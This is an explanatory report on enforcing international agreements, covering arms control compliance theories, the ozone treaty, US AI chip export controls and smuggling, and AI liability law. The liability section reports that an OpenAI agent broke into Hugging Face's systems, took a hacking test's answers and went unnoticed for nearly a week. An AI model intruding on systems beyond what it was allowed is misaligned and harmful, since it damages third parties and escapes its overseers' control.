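*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examines four violations: the Krasnoyarsk radar, the Iraqi and North Korean weapons programmes, and Germany's evasion of the limits that the Versailles Treaty put on its armed forces after the First World War. France wanted to enforce those limits strictly and Britain was more sympathetic to German complaints, but by 1927 both were tired of enforcing them. When Hitler openly renounced the limits in 1935, they only protested. In three of the four cases, the violator cared more about cheating than the other governments cared about stopping it. Only the radar dispute ended peacefully with the violation corrected.

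As Koch and colleagues acknowledge, deterrence had failed in all four cases, since each was a violation. This limits what the cases can prove. They published the study with the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control. The institute still complains that Washington is "loath" to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

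A treaty with many members has a further problem that Iklé hardly considered. Roberts points out that most members may be in no danger from a particular violation. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments took little in Iraq's.

### Help and persuasion

In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that this discussion misunderstood violators, because governments rarely set out to break a treaty. They argued that officials follow existing rules because reopening every decision takes time, that governments negotiate treaties that suit them, and that most people in government feel bound by law. They conceded that nobody can prove this by counting cases, since it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's invasion of Kuwait against all the years in which it did not invade Turkey, and adopted it as a working assumption.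 They developed their case in a book two years later.

They trace most breaches to three other causes:

- **Unclear rules.** The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) banned import quotas. The Nixon administration imposed none on Japanese steel, but it arranged for Japanese producers to limit their American sales "voluntarily". Lawyers could argue either way about whether this was a breach.
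- **Weak capacity.** Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it controlled. Most of the others were developing countries without the staff or expertise to collect the figures.
- **Time.** A government may need years to change an industry or pass new laws, so it can look like a violator while it is still catching up.

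If these are the causes, sanctions are mostly wasted. The Chayeses recommend money and technical help, clearer procedures for disputes, and more openness about what each state is doing. They also think treaties can survive some disobedience, much as American police tolerate drivers who go ten miles an hour over the limit. When a state cheats deliberately, other members should keep asking it to explain itself. Each answer leaves it with fewer excuses, until it must either comply or openly defy the rule.

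They cite Krasnoyarsk as a success for this method, but the United States had also linked the dispute to progress on future arms control agreements. Their other hard cases involved threats too. Japan accepted a temporary halt to whaling after the United States threatened trade sanctions. It accepted a ban on ivory imports after the United States hinted at sanctions, and when it risked losing the chance to host the treaty's next conference.

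The three causes also fail to explain compliance with the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, which limits air pollution in Europe. Its language is clear, its members had enough time, and those with greater political capacity did not comply better.

### Easy treaties and hard ones

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that most states keep most treaties but question what this proves. They imagine a school-board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do harm. She attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and hears equally few mistakes in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra that rehearses less may have chosen easier music.

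Governments also choose what to attempt in a treaty. Downs and colleagues call a treaty "deep" if it makes states behave very differently from how they would have without it. SALT II, the 1979 successor to the first agreement on missile launchers, was shallow by this measure. It cut launchers but let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%, which fitted both sides' existing plans. Governments need little willpower, and few threats of punishment, to comply with such a treaty.

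The invented numbers below show what one government gains each year from a shallow treaty and a deep one.

| What happens | Shallow treaty | Deep treaty |
|---|---|---|
| There is no treaty | 0 | 0 |
| Both sides comply | 2 | 10 |
| It cheats while the other complies | 3 | 35 |
| It complies while the other cheats | −2 | −20 |

Suppose that a government suffers 2 in embarrassment and lost trust when it breaks its word. Cheating on the shallow treaty then brings 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 it gets by complying, so the treaty holds without any formal penalty. This is the situation the Chayeses describe. Cheating on the deep treaty still brings 33, compared with 10 for complying. To remove the extra 23, the other side would have to suspend the treaty for at least three years, which would deprive the cheat of 10 a year.

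These numbers also illustrate the Chayeses' point about capacity. If a poor country had to spend 12 a year to comply with the deep treaty, it would lose 2 overall, so a threat to end the treaty would not deter it from cheating. A grant of 3 would make membership worthwhile. But the country could take the grant and still cheat, so help does not remove the need for a penalty.

Downs and colleagues make the same argument with a model of two countries whose tariffs start at 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each side expects two periods of retaliation for cheating. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits, and even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including an interest rate of 5%.

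Real trade rules developed roughly as this model predicts. Under GATT, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When members agreed on much stricter rules in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), which authorises retaliation unless every member objects. Enforcement still depended on powerful members' consent. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, and a losing government could then stall a ruling by appealing it.

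Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954, treaties limited how much oily water a tanker could discharge at sea, where almost nobody was watching, and many captains ignored the limits. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and nearly all owners complied. The Chayeses attribute this compliance to a rule that officials could easily check. Downs and colleagues point out that a port could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine. The two explanations are compatible, since port officials needed to know which ships to detain.

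The INF Treaty and the 1991 START treaty are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, because both made deep cuts without providing for penalties. They suggest that the cuts were shallower than they looked, since the Soviet Union had changed so much that it no longer wanted the weapons. This may be true, but a critic could fairly object that any deep treaty that survives can be relabelled as shallow afterwards. Downs and colleagues also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have increased cooperation more than penalties and dispute procedures combined.

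Their explanation for weak penalties is less flattering to governments than the Chayeses'. Political leaders know that an industry at home may one day press them to break the rules, so they agree on penalties light enough for them to bear.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Everyone in this debate favours more openness, but openness can endanger the state under inspection, since an inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this danger is the main obstacle to arms control. They say fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why arms control is rare, because a state can always let inspectors in.

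A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. Inspection must reveal enough to deter cheating, and it must not give the other side so large a military advantage that it would rather attack or resume the arms race than keep the deal. **If every level of inspection fails at least one of these requirements, no deal is possible.**

For a deal without inspectors, in which the rival relies on spies and satellites, Coe and Vaynman write the first requirement as

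*δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k*

The right-hand side is the temptation to arm secretly. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Success gives the state *W* instead of the *V* it would get if the deal collapsed. On the left, *S* is what the two sides together gain by avoiding an arms race or war. This is the most the rival can offer as a reward for complying. A state that cheats loses that reward if it succeeds, because its new weapons are then visible, or if it fails and the rival detects the attempt, which happens with probability *τ*. The factor *δ*, slightly below 1, discounts the future.

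With invented values of *δ* = 0.95, *λ* = 0.1, *S* = 2, *W* − *V* = 12 and *k* = 0.1, the rival must detect about half of all failed attempts. If its satellites and spies detect only 30%, the deal needs inspectors. But if inspections intrusive enough to close the gap would also show the rival how to win a war, the two sides cannot reach a workable deal.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits without them. The powers did limit battleships and other large warships, which spies could count. Coe and Vaynman also argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s because it feared the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein, but Koch and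 colleagues say Saddam's real reasons may never be known.

The model assumes that the rival ends the deal when it catches a violation, the step Iklé doubted. It also suggests a use for penalties that the other authors do not discuss. If outsiders could add a heavy fine or embargo to the loss of *S*, a lower chance of detection would be enough, and the inspected state could keep more of its secrets.

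### What 224 studies found

Hoffman and colleagues (2022) tried to settle part of the argument with statistics in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Hoffman writes in an article for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records to find 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. The team then combined the numerical estimates from the 82 better-quality studies.

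Hoffman and colleagues found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other areas (the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, the sea and security), enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to improve results. This supports Downs and his co-authors. But the study also found that successful treaties worked more through social pressure and shared norms than through long-term legal processes, which is closer to the Chayeses' view.

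Such comparisons are limited evidence of a treaty's effects, because governments choose whether to join and those that do often differ from those that stay out. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, the study found that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had probably increased child labour. Almost every country has ratified that convention, so researchers have few non-members to compare with its members, and other changes around the time of joining could produce the same pattern.

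Governments also choose which treaties include penalties. The statistics exaggerate the effect of penalties if governments accept them mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, and understate it if governments save them for the hardest problems. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, tells policymakers only that enforcement mechanisms "could" make other treaties more effective.

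### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used a penalty that avoids some of the problems Iklé raised. It controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members first agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, then decided in 1990 to phase them out. To penalize countries outside the treaty, members stopped buying CFCs from them and later stopped selling CFCs to them.

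This made staying out more expensive as membership grew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country saves 6 a year by staying out but loses 0.1 in trade for every member. With 30 members it loses 3 and stays out, but with 100 it loses 10 and is better off joining. The members could easily keep the ban in place because it cost them little and protected their own chemical companies from outside competitors.

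Every UN member state eventually ratified the protocol. *Lessons for COP30*, an article by the environmental news site Earth.Org, credits it with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances worldwide.

The trade ban was only one reason the protocol succeeded. In 1990 richer members agreed to help developing countries pay for the change, and China and India joined within two years. Companies had also found substitutes for CFCs. Downs and colleagues considered the protocol shallow, citing economists who thought its early targets mostly recorded cuts that polluters were already willing to make. That criticism fits the 1987 targets better than the complete phase-out, which required much more.

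The ban put pressure on countries outside the treaty because they wanted to trade with members. A country that could make its own AI chips and sell AI services mainly at home would lose much less by staying out of an AI treaty. It might also expect staying out to bring far larger benefits than cheap refrigerators.

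## 2022–2026: Export controls on AI chips

The United States can cut off companies that need AI chips, much as the Montreal Protocol's members cut off trade with outsiders. Since October 2022 it has used this power mainly against China. It has done so without a treaty, through export controls, which forbid sending listed goods or technology abroad without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes the rules for chips and decides who gets a licence.

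### How American law reaches a foreign factory

A ban on shipments from the United States would miss most AI chips, because a chip flown from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to Shanghai never enters the United States. But making these chips depends on American suppliers. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make many of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect a chip's layers, and chip designers rely on software from Cadence and Synopsys. Even ASML's Dutch lithography machines contain a light source from San Diego.

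BIS uses this dependence through the foreign direct product rule, which brings some goods made abroad under American export law. In simplified form, a manufacturer in Taiwan has to answer four questions about an AI chip:

1. Is the chip powerful enough to be on the American control list?
2. Did the manufacturer use listed American technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology?
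3. Does the manufacturer know, or have reason to know, that the chip is going to a restricted country or company?
4. Has BIS granted a licence?

For almost any advanced chip, the answer to the second question is yes. If the first and third answers are also yes and there is no licence, shipping the chip breaks American law. BIS can then fine the manufacturer or stop American companies from sending it machines, software and spare parts.

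In 2020 the United States restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei of foreign-made chips produced with American technology. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei in May and stopped deliveries in September, although Huawei was one of its largest customers. The United States did not have to send officials into Taiwanese factories. It had made a similar legal claim in 1982, when its ban on equipment for the Soviet Union also covered foreign goods made with American technology. Some foreign governments told their companies to disobey that ban, but Taiwan did not do so in 2020.

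The October 2022 controls extended the method to advanced chips and supercomputers for China, as Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) describes. A year later BIS listed 13 more Chinese chip developers and subsidiaries. Foreign factories now need a licence to supply them, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added versions of the rule that cover chipmaking equipment.

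### Rules and workarounds

BIS ranks chips by their total processing performance (TPP):

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation*

Nvidia's H200 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The newer B200, from the Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000.

The 2022 rule restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the connection to 400 and sold the modified chips, the A800 and H800, in China. BIS (2023) closed this gap by dropping the connection-speed test. It also began requiring licences for exports to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad and to dozens of countries that smugglers might use. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored only 2,368 but had fast memory that made it useful for running finished models.

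Other buyers hid their identities. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, in 2024 after it emerged that chips TSMC had made for Sophgo matched part of a Huawei AI processor. In response, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise.

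In the same week of January 2025, the Biden administration issued the broadest rule so far, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required licences worldwide, with exceptions for 18 close allies and limits on most other countries. The basic limit per country was 790 million TPP over three years, equal to about 50,000 H100 or H200 chips. The rule also controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Chip companies and several friendly governments protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026.

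Trump also reopened some sales to China. His government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December he announced that the company could sell its much stronger H200 to "approved customers", The Washington Times (2025) reported. The government would take 25%.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips, such as Nvidia's H200, that have a performance score under 21,000 and meet a limit on memory speed. Sellers must show that American customers will not have to wait, and sales of each product to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips over the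 internet.

China has used its own export controls to press for looser American rules. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"* (2025) explains. This would have stopped a blacklisted company from buying through a subsidiary. The next month China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, including its own version of the foreign direct product rule. Both governments then suspended their new measures under a trade truce. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the American measure suspended until 10 January 2027.

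### Renting computing power abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that could not buy the newest chips could often rent time on them in another country's data centre. Export controls apply to goods, and these rentals sent no goods to China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) had confirmed in May that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence to receive chips, but a Malaysian or Singaporean owner could still rent them to Chinese developers.

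Since 19 November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to export the chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. By comparison, DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have a combined TPP of about 32 million.

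Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips among connected buildings. A Chinese developer might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected companies, but training one large model that way would be hard. The rule also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving the chips, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable".

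BIS also added a licence requirement for all advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of smuggling. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose easier access to American technology. These threats apply even to states that have not promised to control chips, but they also give those states a reason to look for other suppliers.

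### Smuggling and penalties

The maximum criminal penalty for each violation is 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. BIS can also impose civil fines without a criminal trial. The Compute Law Blog puts the maximum civil fine at $374,474 per violation, but the law allows twice the value of the transaction if that is more. A smuggler who expects to make 20% on a shipment should be deterred by a fine of twice its value if the chance of having to pay is above 10%. A shell company with no assets can't pay the fine, so prosecutors need to catch the people behind it.

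Large companies have paid penalties for violating export controls. In 2023 the American disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for sending foreign-made drives to Huawei in breach of the foreign direct product rule. In 2025 Cadence pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $140 million for selling design software to a Chinese military university.

Chip smuggling cases have grown quickly. In December 2025 prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, which targeted a network that had moved at least $160 million of hardware, according to FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked 'Operation Gatekeeper' broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* (2025). A Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty, and the government had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

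In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two others. Prosecutors allege that the three sent servers with H200 and B200 chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia, Fortune (2026) reported. The scheme allegedly used false shipping papers and unmarked boxes and involved about $2.5 billion in purchases during 2024 and 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026). At $300,000 to $500,000 per eight-chip server, $2.5 billion would buy 40,000 to 67,000 chips.

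On 8 December a new indictment linked the case to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips (Oreskovic 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or Super Micro. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the company could hardly control what its "customer's customer's customer" did.

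The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) that companies cannot be left to police such sales themselves. But companies can still help investigators, as Nvidia and Super Micro did in an earlier case by tipping them off about three people who tried to buy 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of Thai companies, according to The Daily Signal.

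Nobody knows how many restricted chips are smuggled into China. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relied heavily on press reports of individual smuggling networks. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. Both methods miss smugglers who leave no trace, but they could also overcount if sellers claim to have stock they do not.

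BIS has few people to look for them. In 2024, it had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of $191 million to control exports of every kind of sensitive civilian technology. One export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The bureau also had help writing the November 2026 rule from the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to BIS (2026).

### Chips that report their location

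A chip could help inspectors by proving roughly where it is. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so for a round trip of *t* milliseconds

*distance ≤ 100 × t km*

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 km away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore, could not reply to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds.

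Someone might defeat the check by extracting the chip's secret key and answering from another machine. A chip that doesn't respond may be broken, switched off or stolen. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show who is using it remotely. Such checks could also put off lawful buyers. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown features in the H20, and the company denied that the chip had them.

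Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, one of three export control bills in the House's final version of the annual defence bill. On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass all three within days. A House committee's March version of the act gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way of detecting smuggled chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the department could choose location checks, physical audits or other methods. The audits had to be only "periodic", and Rehman objects that a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence.

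The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. BIS can already refuse to license those sales, but a president can change a BIS policy much more easily than a law. The Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment, including ASML's. Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, a year earlier. The Chinese government objected to the current bills in July, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

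### Nuclear suppliers and the lost veto

In 1974, India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. India had promised to use both peacefully. The test showed governments that peaceful exports can help to build a bomb, and the main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common guidelines in 1978. The group now has 48 members. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own licences.

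A.Q. Khan showed how buyers could get around such controls. He took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the mid-1970s, then bought parts from European companies for Pakistan's programme. Many of these parts fell just outside the control lists or had other uses. His network later supplied other countries, including Libya, until the early 2000s, using front companies in Dubai and parts made in Malaysia. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in 2004 the UN Security Council required all states to adopt export controls on such goods.

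Chip smugglers also use front companies and third countries, but their task is harder in one way. Khan sold designs and machine tools that let a country make its own centrifuges, whereas a smuggled chip does not help its owner make more chips. A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of chips, and better ones every few years. Chip leaks therefore matter less than leaks in the nuclear case, as long as the machines that make chips do not leak too.

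During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, which began work in 1950. Each member could veto the others' exports of listed items, but some companies still evaded the controls. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, and Congress later banned imports from both companies for three years.

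CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members agree on lists of sensitive goods by consensus, so Russia can block new items, and each member decides for itself what to license. The United States therefore could not have relied on Wassenaar for its chip controls in 2022. It had to negotiate separately with Japan and the Netherlands, which announced their own controls on chipmaking machines in 2023.

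### Slower progress or faster substitution

According to the data-centre company Introl, Huang has argued that the controls failed because they encouraged China to make its own chips. He has a commercial interest in this view, since he sells the chips that China would otherwise buy, but there is evidence for it. The controls gave Huawei customers who would probably have preferred Nvidia. When the United States allowed sales of H20 chips again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, though the machine had not yet made a working chip.

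China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, however, and set up a national investment fund for it in 2014. Building that industry has proved difficult. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He has an interest in saying that his controls work, but even twice that number would be well below the estimated one million or so H20s that Nvidia sold China the year before. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money.

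Both sides cite DeepSeek's V3, a strong model trained on relatively few chips. But Nvidia had designed those chips to comply with the 2022 rule, so V3 is better evidence of a loophole and of clever engineering than of how a developer would manage without American chips. FDD judges that China is still behind the United States in AI, but American companies have also spent far more, so the gap does not prove that the controls work.

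The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers but strengthened their domestic chip suppliers. Those suppliers still need chipmaking machines, so the restrictions on machines are likely to matter for longer than the restrictions on chips.

### What a safety condition would add

None of these rules requires a developer to make its models safe. A company in California can buy as many Blackwell chips as it can afford and train on them without BIS's permission, because the chips don't leave the country. A Chinese company that tested its models more carefully than any American rival would still face the presumption of refusal for the same chips.

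BIS attaches some conditions to licences. Since 2024 it has let approved foreign data centres receive chips more easily if they meet security requirements. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary, the withdrawn diffusion rule offered access to buyers who accepted "certain safety and security mitigations". The conditions on H200 sales include laboratory tests, which check the chip's performance, not the behaviour of any AI model.

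The Nuclear Suppliers Group went further in 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. Its members agreed to supply reactors and fuel only to states that put all their nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards, which include inspections. The five recognised nuclear powers were exempt. In 2008 the group also exempted India at American urging, although India had not accepted inspection of its military plants.

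A chip licence could work in a similar way, for example by requiring a data centre's customers to test large models and admit outside evaluators. If a customer broke the condition, BIS could refuse to license more chips, though those already delivered would keep working. The offer could influence only developers the United States was willing to supply, because a Chinese company that expects refusal whatever it does has no reason to accept inspection in return for chips.

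## 2022–2026: Liability for harm caused by AI

American export controls do not limit which models a developer in California can train in the United States, but people harmed by those models can sue the developer for damages. These lawsuits enforce rules only after harm has occurred, but victims bring them themselves, so enforcement does not depend on a regulator noticing the harm. A company that expects to pay for accidents also has a reason to prevent them.

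### What a victim has to prove

In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own agent was responsible, according to Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*. If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it would have to prove four things:

1. OpenAI had a duty to take reasonable care not to harm companies like Hugging Face.
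2. OpenAI breached that duty, for example by failing to watch the agent.
3. The breach caused the break-in, which proper monitoring would have prevented.
4. Hugging Face suffered a loss that the law compensates.

The claimant normally has to show that each of these is more likely than not. Carelessness is hard to prove when the evidence is in the developer's own logs. Damages also depend on the size of the loss, however alarming the failure was. The agent reportedly took only the answers to a test of hacking ability, so Hugging Face might recover little more than the cost of cleaning up.

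Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay for any injury the animal causes, no matter how good the cage is. American courts apply a similar rule to "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting, and Porcaro wants them to treat advanced AI the same way. Unlike negligence, strict liability makes developers pay even for accidents that happen despite their care, so they also have to consider whether a risky system is worth running at all.

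Product liability depends on whether the product was defective. Lawyers often call it strict liability, but in many American states a victim who blames a product's design must show that a safer design was feasible, which is close to proving that the manufacturer was careless.

### Two European directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people bring negligence claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and the centre-right replied that the EU already had the AI Act (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over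 AI liability rules*).

The EU did revise its rules on defective products. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly counts software as a product, and it deals with several of the obstacles that victims face:

- If a victim presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
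- The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is likely to be right. The company may then try to rebut the presumption.
- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue its importer or authorised representative instead.
- A company cannot limit its liability to victims through its terms of service.

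A German victim of a Californian chatbot may therefore have someone to sue in Europe, whereas the Dutch authority had no one there to pursue when it fined Clearview. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face could not use it. They can claim for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost personal data. A developer can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. This defence could be generous for AI, which its own makers understand poorly.

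The directive also does little about systems that cause harm before release, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it never put on the market or into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes growing concern about accidents during testing, and the Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a new act to cover them.

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In September, only three had finished and twelve more had drafts, according to Baird (2026). The new rules apply to products put on the market after 8 December. People harmed by older models have to rely on the 1985 directive, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers software.

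### American courts and chatbots

In May 2025, a judge in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge found that the journalist had not believed the story, that Walters had lost nothing because of it, and that OpenAI was not negligent merely for releasing a system it knew could make mistakes.

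Two days later a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI go ahead. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* quotes the ruling at length. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". She was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which the First Amendment would protect. She also let Garcia sue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of the app, the underlying model.

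The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective. Goldman, a critic of the ruling, argues that nobody can discuss an app's design without discussing what it expresses. He also fears that if developers are strictly liable for what other firms build on their models, they will stop supplying those firms.

In January 2026, before any higher court could rule on these questions in Garcia's case, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the vast majority of American injury claims end in settlement or dismissal, so they leave other courts little precedent to follow. The families received something, and Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats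 in November 2025, when it faced pressure from regulators as well as the lawsuits.

Other families have sued OpenAI. In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents filed the first case against the company over a teenager's suicide. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken its terms of use. Causation will be difficult to prove in many of these cases because a person in distress has usually had other troubles and influences.

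Juries can divide the blame for harm between a company and the person using its product. In August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software, and the driver responsible for the rest. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. Tesla said it would appeal.

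### Congress and the White House

Donald Trump's administration prefers liability to new safety rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks say existing law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law might be too weak, and that few precedents show whether the developer or the customer should pay when an AI agent causes harm.

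Several proposals, none of which is law, would make suing easier. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let victims bring product liability claims under federal law (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*). In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

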